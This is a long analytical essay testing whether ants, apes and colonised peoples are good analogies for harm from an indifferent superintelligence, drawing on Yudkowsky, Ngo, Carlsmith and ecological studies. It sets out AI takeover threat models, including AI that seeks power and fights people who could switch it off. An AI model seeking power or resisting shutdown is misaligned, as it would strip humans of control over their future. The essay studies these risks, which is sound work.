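# Ants, apes, Neanderthals and colonised peoples as analogies for harm from indifferent AI

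## What the comparisons claim and how to test them

Many warnings about artificial intelligence compare humanity with the animals and societies that more powerful humans have destroyed. Stephen Hawking used the example of ants on the site of a dam. Other writers cite apes whose forests people have cut down, the Neanderthals, or the peoples conquered by European empires. In each comparison, an AI stands in for the powerful humans and humanity for those in their way. The writers usually mean a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, and argue that it could kill people without hating them.

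The best-known statement of the idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he wrote that an indifferent AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People who quote the line tend to leave out the scenario around it. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human one. It spends about a week of ordinary time acquiring molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and can then rearrange any matter it reaches to suit its goal. It doesn't need robot armies or blackmail. People die unless the AI takes the effects on them into account when choosing its plans, and nothing in the scenario gives it a reason to do so.

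Yudkowsky later put the same thought in economic terms, in a challenge that the economist Bryan Caplan answered point by point. Yudkowsky's example is a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Caplan (2016) quotes him as saying that leaving you alive is an opportunity cost for such a system, because it gives up the paperclips it could have made from you. Caplan, a sceptic, granted that AIs are not automatically nice.

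### Indifference and its rivals

The indifference model is the view that a powerful AI would harm people as a side effect of pursuing other goals, without wishing them ill. Eden (2016) reports in *The Singularity Controversy* that nearly all scientifically informed accounts of superintelligence attribute the danger to indifference and dismiss the idea of machines spontaneously turning malicious as anthropomorphic fantasy.

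Films have mostly shown AI as hostile or exploitative rather than indifferent. Eden's example of a hostile AI is Skynet in *Terminator*, which sends killer robots to gun down crowds. In *The Matrix*, machines exploit people by farming their bodies for electricity. Eden finds this highly unlikely, and notes that a body generates about as much electricity as a potato and costs a lot more to farm. Unlike the AI in Yudkowsky's example, which would use people for their atoms, an exploiter needs its victims alive, at least for a while. In a question session after Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast Bankless, a listener objected that he wrongly assumes an AI would have no use for humans.

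An AI might also remove people because they compete with it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described this danger in a passage that AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* reproduces: if two species both want to be the dominant one on the planet, and only one can be, they will come into conflict. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI; the page dates from 2024.)

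An AI might also care about people. If sparing them required little sacrifice, even slight concern would be enough to save them. The indifference model therefore applies in such cases only if the AI has almost no concern for people. That is a stronger assumption than it first appears, since most humans are not that indifferent to apes.

Competition might end an AI's care for people, though, even if no one is cruel. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a November 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, describes two imaginary states run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state is devoted to its citizens' pleasures. The other spends less on its citizens and more on resources and technology. The second state grows stronger, may take over the first, and may eventually dispense with its own people too.

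What would save the weaker party differs from motive to motive, and this is the practical reason for keeping them apart:

| Motive | What the stronger party wants | What would keep the weaker party alive |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Something else, such as land or materials | Sparing them costs almost nothing |
| Hostility | Their suffering or death | Escape or successful defence |
| Exploitation | Their labour, bodies or tribute | They stay useful |
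| Removal of a rival | An end to their competition or interference | They pose no threat |
| Care | Their welfare | The care lasts and outweighs other goals |

The line between indifference and rivalry is blurry. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, starts from the hypothesis that capable agents with plans will tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. He contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not *try* to stay where it is. An AI that sought power would work against the people who wanted to stop it. It could start with no feelings about humans and still end up fighting them, because they can switch it off. A sensible rule is to count a case as indifference if the victims die because of where they live or what they are made of, and as rivalry if they die because of what they might do.

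### An old comparison

Analogies that set animals beside conquered peoples are far older than computers. H. G. Wells used them to introduce his Martians in the first chapter of *The War of the Worlds* (1898). The Martians study humanity as a man with a microscope might study the creatures in a drop of water, and humans are to them what monkeys and lemurs are to humans. Wells then asks his readers not to judge the invaders too harshly. He writes that humans wiped out the bison and the dodo, and that European immigrants exterminated the Tasmanians within fifty years. He asks whether we are "such apostles of mercy as to complain" if the Martians fight in the same spirit.

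Wells was wrong that the Tasmanians were wiped out, since Aboriginal Tasmanians have living descendants. He also placed them among humanity's "inferior races", but the comparison doesn't depend on that ranking. It requires only that colonised peoples had less power than their colonisers, which implies nothing about their worth or intelligence. The old ranking still has some influence. Cave (2020) connects the ethics of AI with the history of intelligence testing, eugenics and colonialism, and argues that the habit of equating intelligence with dominance feeds fears of superintelligence.

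His Martians are not purely indifferent either. Their intellects are "vast and cool and unsympathetic", but their planet is cooling and dying, and they envy the Earth and plan a war to take it. They are more like settlers who want land than a road crew that never notices the ants.

Wells cited these cases to shame his readers, so he needed only the fact that humans had done such things. Writers on AI cite them as evidence about what will happen. That evidence is relevant only if whatever caused the outcome on Mauritius or in Tasmania has some counterpart in the future they predict.

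### The second species argument

According to the second species argument, the best-developed forecast of this kind, humans dominate other species through superior minds, so a more capable AI would come to dominate humans. The AI researcher Richard Ngo named the argument and noted that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had called the same worry the "gorilla problem". Carlsmith has since summarised it as a warning that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

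AI Impacts gives the simplest version of the argument. When people and other animals want the same land, people generally get it because they are more cognitively capable. If another "species" with better cognitive abilities appears, and on this argument AI will be that species, then humans will lose control of the future and the future will lose most of its value.

Put this way, the argument leaves out what the AI would be trying to do. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, fills the gap. He defends the view that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance of all four of the following:

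1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human goals and trade off against them.
4. The development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

The third item describes misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what its makers intended. The fourth is an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world.

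Animal history bears mainly on the step from superior intelligence to control. It provides no evidence about whether engineers will build a superintelligence, and very little about whether such a system would be an agent with its own goals or what those goals would be, because humans already had goals. Ngo acknowledges this weakness in the conclusion to his report, where he writes that human success depended on a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as on intelligence, and that his arguments about the goals of AIs may have relied too heavily on anthropomorphism. He also ranks his four premises by how sure he is of each, given the ones before it. He is surest that people will build superintelligent AIs, next surest that misaligned ones would gain control, less sure that their goals would conflict with ours, and least sure that they would be agents with large-scale goals. The animal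 cases therefore mainly support a premise he already found fairly secure, and add little support for the two he is least sure of.

The colonial cases can show how a group with more power treats a group with less, which is relevant to what happens after an AI has more power than humans. They cannot show that a better mind brings dominance, because colonisers and colonised belonged to one species and had the same kind of brain.

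Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, he points out, and never had the fate of the mice in their hands. He gives more weight to the fact that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. Having said so, he keeps the comparison as background and rests his case on an argument with six premises:

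1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand how power works.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, on the order of a trillion dollars.
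5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith assigned a rough probability to each of his six premises, given the earlier ones, and in April 2021 arrived at about 5 per cent for all six together. By May 2022 he had raised the figure to more than 10 per cent. None of the premises mentions an animal, so a reader who rejects every ant and ape analogy still has to answer his argument. Finding the ape analogy convincing isn't enough to make the case either, because the incentives and the engineering still have to be explained.

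### When an analogy supports its conclusion

Philosophers have worked out fairly clear standards for arguments from analogy, which Paul Bartha surveys in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Such an argument starts with a *source* that we know about and a *target* that we want to know about. The source resembles the target in certain respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature or something like it. In the second species argument, the source is the relation between humans and other animals, the target is the relation between AI and humans, and the further feature is domination.

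John Maynard Keynes introduced terms for the parts of an analogy in 1921. The *positive analogy* is the list of known similarities, and the *negative analogy* is the list of known differences. The *neutral analogy* consists of the features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The conclusion always concerns one of these neutral features, because if we already knew that the target had the feature, we would not need the argument.

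An analogy can't be judged by counting similarities and differences, because an extra similarity can weaken it. Bartha's entry gives an example. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is colder than ancient Mars was, and so more like Antarctica, but ancient Mars is more likely to have had life because cold makes it harder for organisms to survive.

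In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse represented an analogy as two columns, one for each domain. Similarities and differences between the domains run across the columns. Connections within a domain, such as the one between a mild climate and the presence of life, run down its column. Hesse required these connections to be causal, meaning that the shared features have to help bring about the feature that the argument carries over.

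Bartha's 2010 account keeps the core of this but loosens it slightly. He requires a clear link in the source between the shared features and the further feature, which he calls *prior association*. He also requires reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it, which he calls *potential for generalization*. The link can be a proof, as in geometry, or a strong correlation. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory and predicted that pointed rods would attract lightning too, though he knew of no cause that tied those properties to attraction by pointed rods. With history we can rarely compile such a list, so the link has to be a cause.

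Testing each historical comparison requires identifying what caused the harm. In a hypothetical invasion, nine in ten inhabitants die, most of them from a disease the invaders unknowingly carried. The invaders have better weapons, as an AI might, but the weapons don't cause most of the deaths. Predicting a similar death toll from AI would require identifying something that would have the same effect as the disease. The lack of such a counterpart is a relevant difference, meaning one that affects whether a conclusion about one case applies to the other. Many differences are irrelevant. For example, ants have six legs and humans have two, but this doesn't affect whether a bulldozer would kill them.

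Carlsmith's point about design may be a critical difference on the target's side, since no ape chose what humans would want. If developers can choose what an AI will want, and they succeed, its superior ability need not lead to harm. If they try and fail, the difference does not change the outcome. We cannot learn from the analogy which of these will happen.

Analogies that work can still differ in how strongly they support their conclusions. According to Bartha, people who call a conclusion plausible may mean that it deserves investigation or that it has a decent probability. Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets made only the first, weaker claim. Reid argued that the planets orbit the same sun as the Earth and rotate on their axes, and some have moons, so it is "not unreasonable" to think that something lives there. These similarities are not enough to estimate the probability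 of life on Mars.

Most of the comparisons with AI easily meet the modest standard of showing that such harm is possible. The dodo's extinction is enough to show that one species can wipe out another without planning to. To show that such an outcome is *likely*, one would need to know how often it happens across all encounters between a far stronger party and a far weaker one, including those that nobody writes about because the weaker party survived. Rats, for example, have done well out of human civilisation. The article in Scientific American gives the larger-scale example of bacteria, which carried on after animals and plants evolved, some living much as before and others moving into animals' guts.

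The usual cases are also limited as evidence of how likely harm is, because the stronger party in all of them is *Homo sapiens*. One of the textbook rules for analogies that Bartha lists is that several analogies pointing to the same conclusion make it stronger. The ants, the apes and the conquered peoples do point the same way, but we can learn much more from them about one dominant species and its habits than about dominant agents in general.

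Some of the people who worry most about AI also doubt how much these comparisons can show. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky classed comparisons between species as "unreliable metaphors". He thought the species metaphor was the closest one available and that its main lesson was to get the AI right before building it, but he did not believe it could support detailed stories about what an AI would do. The blog post *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) is more favourable to metaphors as teaching aids and prompts to intuition, but cautions against any article that declares an outcome certain because AI is "just like" something else.

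### Motive, speed and survival

We can compare the historical cases with one another and with AI by asking why the stronger party did harm, how fast the harm came, and who survived.

The question of motive uses the five headings in the table above. A large group seldom has one motive. A government may want revenue from a territory while the settlers on the frontier hate the people who live there and a missionary tries to protect them. The best evidence is usually what the stronger party did when it had little to lose by sparing the weaker one. If it spared them, that is consistent with indifference, and perhaps with a little care. If it went out of its way to kill them, it had some other motive.

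Speed matters because it decides whether the weaker party, or its friends, can notice what is happening and respond. Yudkowsky's story allows about a week before the AI has the tools it needs. Historical declines took longer, and they ran over such different spans and population sizes that raw totals are hard to compare. One common measure is the halving time, the number of years a declining population takes to fall by half. If a population falls from N0 to N1 in t years, and loses the same fraction each year, then N1 = N0 × (1/2)^(t/T), where T is the halving time. Solving for T gives:

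T = t × ln 2 / ln(N0/N1)

If a hypothetical population falls from 100 to 25 in 20 years, it has halved twice, from 100 to 50 and from 50 to 25, so its halving time is 10 years. The formula gives the same answer, since ln(100/25) is twice ln 2.

The measure has weaknesses that matter for historical populations. It is an average, so it would also be 10 years if an epidemic had killed 75 of the 100 people in the first winter and nobody had died after that. It also depends on the starting number, which for many peoples is the figure historians argue about most. If the invented population had started at 200, it would have halved three times in the 20 years, and the halving time would be about 6.7 years. Finally, the measure can't describe an extinction, because no number of halvings reduces a population to zero, so one has to use the last reliable count of survivors and give the date of extinction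 separately.

Writers on AI often discuss survival without distinguishing between extinction, mass death and disempowerment. Extinction means nobody is left. Mass death means a large share of a population dies and the rest live on, perhaps to recover. Disempowerment means people remain alive but no longer decide their own future. A people can suffer mass death and disempowerment together, or become disempowered with few deaths.

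The arguments reach different conclusions. Yudkowsky's line about atoms ends in extinction. Ngo's version ends with humanity as the second most powerful "species" on Earth, unable to create a worthwhile future, which could describe a world with billions of living people. Carlsmith treats disempowerment and the claim that it would be a catastrophe as separate premises, so a reader can accept the first and dispute the second. A historical case can therefore be good evidence for one of these conclusions and poor evidence for the others. For example, the conquest of a people who have millions of descendants today is a bad precedent for extinction but may be an excellent one for losing control.

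## Ants in the path of a road or a dam

Few people hate ants, so the comparison with ants fits the indifference model better than any other. Its best-known version comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who took questions on Reddit in 2015. One questioner said that people took his warnings for a belief in evil robots like those in *Terminator*, and asked how he would describe his view. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* quotes his answer that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He asked readers to imagine running a green hydroelectric project with an anthill in the area to be flooded. They would harm the ants by flooding the area, but they wouldn't do it out of spite.

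Hawking concluded from this that people would be in trouble if a superintelligence's goals weren't aligned with human goals, because it would be extremely good at achieving its own. He did not say that its goals would be misaligned. In the same session he thought such an AI was likely to be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and he told readers to distrust anyone who claimed to know whether it would come in their lifetime.

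Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told almost the same story in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, published by Scientific American in October 2015. His version also involves a green hydroelectric plant, and the two are so similar that one man probably got the story from the other. Tegmark first asked his interviewer whether he would stamp on an ant on the pavement for fun, and the interviewer said no. Tegmark then explained that the ants at the dam die because their goals differ from yours and you are more powerful. He concluded that engineers should design AI so that people don't end up like those ants.

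The philosopher and neuroscientist Sam Harris (2016) says in *How the gains we make in AI could ultimately destroy us* that people sometimes take care to step over ants on the pavement, but wipe them out "without a qualm" when the ants get in the way of a building. He concludes that machines could one day treat people with similar disregard, whether or not the machines are conscious. He also says that the slightest divergence between machines' goals and ours could destroy us. The ant example doesn't support this second claim, because ants' goals have almost nothing in common with a builder's.

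Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, used a road in his version of the analogy, which appears in Chris Paine's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*. Musk promoted the film on Twitter in April 2018, as Ducharme reported in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (2018). In it, he says that an AI will wipe people out "as a matter of course" if they stand between it and what it is trying to achieve. It needn't hate people to do so, just as people who build a road don't hate ants, "so goodbye anthill", as quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk*. This sounds more like a forecast than the other versions do, but it still applies only if humanity is in the way of an AI's goal. Musk later told the journalist Kara Swisher, who reminded him that he had once expected AI to treat people like house cats, that the anthill was "a risk not a prediction", according to the exchange reproduced in Picciano's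 *Elon Musk Podcast*.

By September 2026 the comparison was familiar enough for The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* to call it "the so-called ant hill analogy". The columnist, who was not yet convinced that AI would kill everyone, used a crew putting up a skyscraper. He went on to imagine a superintelligence with orders to stop all wars, which kills everybody so that nobody is left to fight. That is no longer the anthill. The victims die because of what they might do, which makes it a case of rivalry. The same goes for the hornets' nest in a 2026 book extract by the biophysicist Gregory Stock. Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, asks how much people worry about a nest that they destroy, but people destroy hornets' nests because hornets sting. (Stock himself expects AI to keep humans, because they are useful.)

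A flooded anthill, like the dodo's extinction, shows only that such harm is possible. None of these speakers estimated how often a superintelligence's projects would harm people in their way. We can at least roughly estimate how often human projects do this to ants.

### How many ants are in the way

The first step is to count the ants. Schultheiss and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, pooled 489 earlier studies from every continent where ants live. Most of their figure comes from samples of fallen leaves, from which researchers had extracted and counted all the ants in a measured area. The team worked out an average density for each type of environment, such as savanna or tropical forest, multiplied it by the area of that environment and added up the results. They included a rougher figure for ants in trees, which came from studies that blew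 insecticide into the canopy and counted what fell. Finally they allowed for the ants that stay in the nest, on the assumption that only about 22 per cent of a colony goes out to forage. The total is 19.8 quadrillion ants, give or take 5 quadrillion. (A quadrillion is a million billion.)

The estimate of 20 quadrillion ants could be too low or too high, according to *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022). It may be too low because few researchers have counted the ants that live in soil. One worldwide study of soil and leaf litter found around 1,000 ants per square metre in tropical forest, where Schultheiss and colleagues had 28 to 58. It may be too high because ant specialists have probably spent more time in unspoilt places than in fields and suburbs. In a separate estimate, *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg,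 Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) puts the dry mass of insects and similar animals in the soil at about 200 million tonnes. Ants make up about a tenth of that, or 20 million tonnes, while the 20 quadrillion ants would weigh about 25 million tonnes dry. The two figures don't cover quite the same ants, but they are close enough for a calculation that needs only the right order of magnitude.

The next input is the length of the world's roads. Meijer and colleagues (2018) combined nearly 60 datasets in their Global Roads Inventory Project and arrived at more than 21 million kilometres in 222 countries. The Earth has about 130 million square kilometres of land free of ice. If the ants were spread evenly over it, and every road were 10 metres wide, then:

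- Density: 20 quadrillion ants ÷ 130 million km² ≈ 150 million per km², or 150 per m².
- One kilometre of road: 1,000 m × 10 m × 150 per m² ≈ 1.5 million ants.
- All roads: 21 million km × 0.01 km = 210,000 km², or about 0.16 per cent of the land.

Musk's road crew therefore displaces about a million and a half ants per kilometre, and building all the world's roads displaced some 32 trillion, less than 0.2 per cent of all ants. The 10-metre width is a guess, since farm tracks are narrower and motorways much wider, and roads also affect the ground beside them. But adding a 20-metre strip on each side raises the share only to about 0.8 per cent.

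But roads are a small part of what humans have done to the land. People have modified 55 per cent of ice-free habitats, according to a figure cited by Fayle and Klimes. If all modified land were as bad for ants as asphalt, more than half of them would have lost their homes, so the important question is how ants fare on land that people have changed but not paved.

The best direct evidence comes from a housing development in an abandoned apple orchard in Indiana. Buczkowski and Richmond (2012), in *The Effect of Urbanization on Ant Abundance and Diversity*, surveyed 15 plots before, during and after a house was built on each. They laid out ten cards per plot, baited with peanut butter and corn syrup, and checked them for ants two hours later. They also searched under rocks and logs. Before construction, an average of 6.3 cards per plot had ants on them. The average fell to 0.9 after builders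 stripped the trees and topsoil, and was 2.1 a year after the house was finished. Of the 20 species found before construction, three were found during it and four a year after it ended.

Harris's building-site example looks accurate up to this point, but Buczkowski and Richmond also sampled 51 houses of various ages in the same development, and the older the house, the more ants they found around it. Nearly all belonged to a few species that do well near people. Pavement ants made up 75 per cent of the ants counted, and odorous house ants another 18 per cent.

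Cities show a similar pattern, with some bad exceptions. *Urban tropical forest islets as hotspots of ants in general* compares sacred groves, patches of forest that people preserve for religious reasons, at three levels of urbanisation. Total ant numbers were about the same at all three, but the more urban groves had fewer native ants and more of one invader, the yellow crazy ant. In *Odorous House Ants (Tapinoma sessile) as Back-Seat Drivers of Localized Ant Decline*, researchers counted nests at sets of 30 sites. Where odorous house ants were absent, urban sites had 178 nests and natural sites 189. Where they were present, natural sites still had 178 but urban ones only 36. The other ants could survive either city life or a strong competitor, but most could not survive both together. Schultheiss and colleagues found less ant activity in urban green spaces than in any other habitat, about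 a sixth of that in savannas, though savannas are mostly warm places where ants would be busier anyway.

Roads do less lasting damage than one might expect. Shimoji, Suwabe and colleagues (2022), in *Resilience of native ant community against invasion of exotic ants*, trapped ants beside six forest roads on the Japanese island of Okinawa, two each aged 5, 15 and 25 years. The ground beside the newer roads was warmer and drier, and exotic ants had moved in. Beside the oldest roads, the vegetation had probably grown back, the ground was cooler and moister, and exotic ants were rare except at the very edge. The researchers found no sign that exotic ants had driven out native ants beside roads of any age, though they studied only six roads and could not choose them at random. Roads also create some habitat as they destroy other habitat. Verges cover up to 0.2 per cent of the world's land, according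 to *Effects of roadside habitat management on epigeic arthropod diversity*, about as much as the road surface in the calculation above.

### The anthills that people move

In some places builders can't just destroy an anthill. Musk's own company, Tesla, faced this restriction less than two years after the documentary, when it began to clear 92 hectares of forest near Berlin for a car factory. The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* (2020) cited local media reports that workers would dig out numerous colonies of forest ants with shovels and small diggers and move them elsewhere. Clean Energy Wire noted that Tesla had published a list of environmental measures, which covered the ants and included 400 birdhouses and new homes for lizards.

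A single ant nest held up a larger project in the same region, a plan to build 2,500 homes on a former American military training ground in Berlin. The developer had already had to resettle 993 sand lizards when someone found the nest of *Formica polyctena*, a wood ant that German law protects. Berlinboxx's *Ameisennest blockiert Neubausiedlung* (2025) reports that the district refused to let the developer move it before spring, because the ants could no longer settle in elsewhere for the winter. Work could continue only if the builders kept 25 metres away from the nest.

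The ants did nothing to bring this about. Other humans cared about them, or about the forests they live in, and had enough power over the developer to make him wait. Most ants, including pavement ants, have no such protection. Still, the cases show that "humans don't care about ants" is too simple. They also suggest that people might fare better than Hawking's ants even if some AIs were indifferent to them, provided that other AIs, or humans who still had authority over AIs, cared about people and could stop the indifferent ones. This protection would not exist if a single indifferent system had all the power.

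### Why people may not share the ants' luck

The ecology makes the anthill story less frightening than its tellers intended. If an AI's projects killed people at the rate that roads kill ants, the result would be a terrible disaster, but the great majority of people would survive. However, this reassurance depends on something about humans that AI may not share.

Ants do well around humans largely because both need oxygen, tolerable temperatures and soil in which plants grow. People don't build cities with poisoned air and sterilised parks, because such cities would kill their citizens along with the ants. Some ants can live even on farmland and lawns, which make up much of the land that humans have modified. Machines need electricity, materials and a way to get rid of heat, so an economy that AIs ran for their own purposes would have no practical reason to keep the air breathable or the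 soil fertile once it stopped depending on human workers.

The small share of land under roads, 0.16 per cent, is not much comfort either if the builder keeps growing. An AI economy that started with the same area and kept doubling it would cover more than four fifths of the land after nine doublings and run out of land during the tenth. An AI economy might not expand like this, and even slight concern for people might stop it early if sparing them took few resources. But a low rate of harm in the early stages is weak evidence about the later ones.

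People also take up more room than ants. Fayle and Klimes calculate that there are about 2.5 million ants for every human, and a colony of pavement ants can live beside a garden path. Humans need fields and fresh water, and most of them rely on supplies from people they will never meet. Scattered verges that would suit billions of ants would be of little use to a town. But people, unlike ants, can see a project coming, understand what it would do to them, and try to stop it or get out of its way.

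### Could the ants make a deal?

That last ability is central to an argument about trade. When someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with people instead of killing them, a common retort is that "we don't trade with ants". In *We don’t trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, asks why we don't. She thinks people assume that ants have nothing to offer and that we could take whatever they had. She argues that ants could do many jobs that humans would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing other insects off crops, checking whether a foundation is rotting or carrying glue into a narrow crack. We can't get most of this by force, since all we can do to ants is kill them and take their dirt.

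She even works out a wage. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, which costs around $3 as sugar. She raises the offer to $5 to tempt them away from foraging for themselves. Then she estimates how much work the ants could do. A colony of meat ants, an Australian species, takes weeks to strip a carcass. If it strips a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a torn-up bread roll, or about 50 grams, so one colony could keep the cafeteria clean for $5 a day. Light cleaning by a person in America costs around $35 an hour, so the ants would be cheaper if a person needed more than about nine minutes a day.

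Grace's calculation is rough, and she words it that way. She doesn't know how many ants it takes to strip a bandicoot, so the colony in the second half of the calculation may not be the same size as the million ants in the first half. But she chose floor cleaning as a job in which ants have little advantage over humans, so the case for having them clean pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers should be much stronger.

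In her view, the deal fails because we can't communicate with ants. We can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return. She allows that the problem may go deeper than language, because an ant may lack the concepts, or the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Yet even a little understanding would be enough to start with. If ants could understand that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, and that staying would get them killed, both sides would gain. An AI will be able to talk to people, so the main reason humans don't trade with ants won't apply.

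Grace concedes that ants can do things humans can't, whereas AI systems will probably at some point be able to do everything humans do. People would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us if we could talk to them. She adds that this need not coincide with AI becoming very powerful, and that people might keep some niche uses for a while. She also points out that even a creature with no skills can offer to move out of the way.

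Readers who commented on the essay disagreed about the obstacle to trading with ants. One argued that ants couldn't do most of the jobs even if we could tell them what to do, because they can't act flexibly or organise themselves for tasks evolution did not prepare them for. On this view the barrier is a gap in thinking, which is more likely to recur between a superintelligence and us. Another commenter answered that a dog's level of understanding would be enough for many of Grace's jobs, and that humans are well above that level. But the same commenter noted that people train dogs rather than trade with them. An AI that liked some human traits might keep people in a reserve and breed the other traits out.

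Others looked for animals that humans do trade with. Monkeys in Bali steal tourists' belongings and return them for snacks, which supports Grace's view that a little communication makes a big difference. Honeybees may also count, if a trade doesn't require both sides to know they are trading.

The most serious objection concerned her concession. One commenter wrote that human bodies are the best available equipment for very few goals, so an AI that kept people only for their usefulness would eventually phase them out. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has similarly replied that an AI would replace its trading partners with something better. But another commenter said that AI still depended on humans for everything it did, and that nobody had explained how it would end that dependence.

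Grace is right that humans' not trading with ants is poor evidence that AI won't trade with humans, since what prevents trade with ants is missing between humans and AI. But under her argument, people are protected only while they have something to sell. They could still offer to move out of the way even after their skills stopped being useful, because moving takes no skill. That offer would be worthless, though, if the AI wanted all the land and people had nowhere left to go.

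The ants in these stories also had no influence over what the humans wanted. In his chapter *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines ants that have somehow got humans to serve their interests, but he grants that the analogy is "very much broken" on this point. Ants could not have made humans serve them, and ants and humans both evolved, while people make AI. Carlsmith made much the same point about the chimpanzees.

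### Motive, speed and survival for the ants

The ant analogy is as strong on motive as the people who used it believed. The builders in Indiana scraped away most of the ants on 15 plots, and nothing suggests that they had any view about ants. But people are not always indifferent to ants. In the same development, 21 of the 51 households had used some form of outdoor pest control in the previous three years, because ants are more of a nuisance in a kitchen than in an orchard. The pest control made no clear difference to the number of ants. The analogy doesn't show how an AI would treat people who became a nuisance to it.

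Where construction harmed the ants, it did so quickly. Buczkowski and Richmond usually took their second sample within two weeks of the start of construction, and by then the number of cards with ants had fallen to a seventh of its earlier level. If the cards are a fair guide to the number of ants, the population halved about every five days or faster. There was no struggle beforehand to serve as a warning. The harm kept pace with the building work, so harm from an indifferent AI could likewise come as fast as the AI builds, and people would have to discover its plans before the work began.

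Whether the analogy suggests that humanity would survive depends on what we compare humanity with. The colony under the road dies, while ants as a group are flourishing. But ants include more than 15,700 named species and subspecies, and humanity is a single species, so it is better compared with one of the 20 species in the orchard. Seventeen of those vanished from the building plots, but they could live on in the overgrown plots next door, which nobody had yet sold or cleared. Whether people would survive an indifferent AI also depends on how much of the Earth it left alone.

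## Great apes and the loss of their forests

Great apes resemble people more closely than ants do, and humans have left them less room. They are large, breed slowly and need a lot of forest. Few people wish apes any harm, yet the International Union for Conservation of Nature classes chimpanzees and bonobos as endangered, and both gorilla species and all three orangutan species as critically endangered (Köster, Lapuente and colleagues, *Human-Borne Pathogens*, 2022).

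The philosopher Nick Bostrom used gorillas as an analogy in his 2014 book about superintelligence. According to the summary in Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans dominate because they have cleverer brains. The fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and humanity's fate would likewise come to depend on a superintelligence. Bostrom made the same comparison on American public radio in KVPR's *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side* (2015), adding that the computers of the day posed no danger and that people have an advantage because "we get to make the first move".

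Stuart Russell, who teaches computer science at Berkeley, called this the "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He told Danny Fortson of The Times that the apes' species "has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", and that people should not want to be in that position with superintelligent machines. Fortson asked whether, if we are the gorillas, we could expect a vastly superior AI to keep working for us. Russell disagreed with the premise, saying in Fortson's paraphrase that only a human mind would assume machines will treat us as we have treated other species. The gorilla problem is therefore about who has control, and Russell does not claim that whoever has it must be cruel or careless. He proposes building machines whose goal is to help people, and which have to work out what that means by asking questions and watching what people do.

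Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has made a more specific claim. He warned that AI systems could reshape the world without human control and that humanity could lose its habitat, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026). People might then live on as a protected curiosity, like animals in a zoo. (The headline has "will", but the article's summary has only "could".)

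Bostrom and Russell claim that the weaker species loses control of its future, which could happen without any deaths. Kokotajlo also names habitat loss as a cause and survivors living under protection as an outcome. Biologists have studied both in apes.

### Orangutans missing from standing forest

The best evidence on how much harm forest loss causes comes from Borneo. Voigt, Wich and colleagues (2018), in *Global demand for natural resources eliminated more than 100,000 Bornean orangutans*, combined field surveys from 1999 to 2015 with maps of land changes over the same period. Orangutans are hard to spot in the canopy, so survey teams counted the nests they build to sleep in. The teams found 36,555 nests, according to The Leakey Foundation's *In 16 Years, Borneo Lost More Than 100,000 Orangutans*. The researchers used these counts to build a statistical model of orangutan density across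 the island, including unsurveyed areas. They then compared the losses with the maps to see what had happened to the land where orangutans disappeared.

The researchers estimated that the island lost 148,500 orangutans in those 16 years. Numbers fell fastest where people had cleared the forest, but these areas accounted for only a small part of the total loss because far more orangutans lived elsewhere. Most of the losses were in primary forest, which people have left largely intact, and in selectively logged forest, where companies cut only some of the trees.

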